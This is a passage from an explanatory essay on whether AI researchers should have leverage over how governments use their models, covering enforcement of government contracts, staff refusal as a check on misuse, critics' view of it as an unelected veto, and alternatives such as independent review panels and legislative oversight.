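A researcher would have more trouble if her case depended on secret facts, such as whether the state had used her model for surveillance. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Pentagon disputed who was to blame for a failed stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court decided that judges could not settle the question without exposing military secrets, so it left each side with the money it already had. The companies kept about $1.35 billion that the government wanted back,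 but could not collect another $1.2 billion they claimed.

Researchers should try to get paid before a dispute begins and to keep the contract's existence public, even if its technical details are secret. Neither precaution would make it much easier to enforce a government promise about how their work will be used. American courts can generally award money for a broken federal contract but will not order the government to perform it, and a later Congress can change the policy. A published law banning the use would offer better protection, because opponents would at least have to repeal it openly or break it.

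### Should researchers have this power?

People who want researchers to keep some leverage see it as a check on misuse. A government that wanted to use AI against its political opponents would need people to build and adapt the models. If enough of them refused, the government would have to drop the plan or explain itself. Their leverage matters most in a secret program, where voters and judges may not find out about an abuse in time to stop it.

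Critics see a veto by unelected specialists. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

Researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace, whether or not they are right. Many of OpenAI's staff stood to gain from a share sale when they forced the board to back down in 2023. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, objects to letting chief executives with huge financial conflicts of interest decide what to release, and would rather have independent scientific panels review AI models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Employees who hold a lot of stock have a similar conflict of interest.

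The objection to a veto is strong when a few irreplaceable people try to block a lawful policy that voters have chosen. It is much weaker against a right to resign or a right to warn legislators with security clearances. A democratic state could grant researchers both rights without giving them control of its policy, because officials can still go ahead after a resignation, though they may have to pay more or wait longer, and legislators can decide that a warning is mistaken.

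If AI systems take over most of the research, a refusal by the remaining staff will stop very little. A state that still wanted a check on misuse would have to give that job to people whose power did not depend on being hard to replace, such as judges or a legislative committee with full access to the project.
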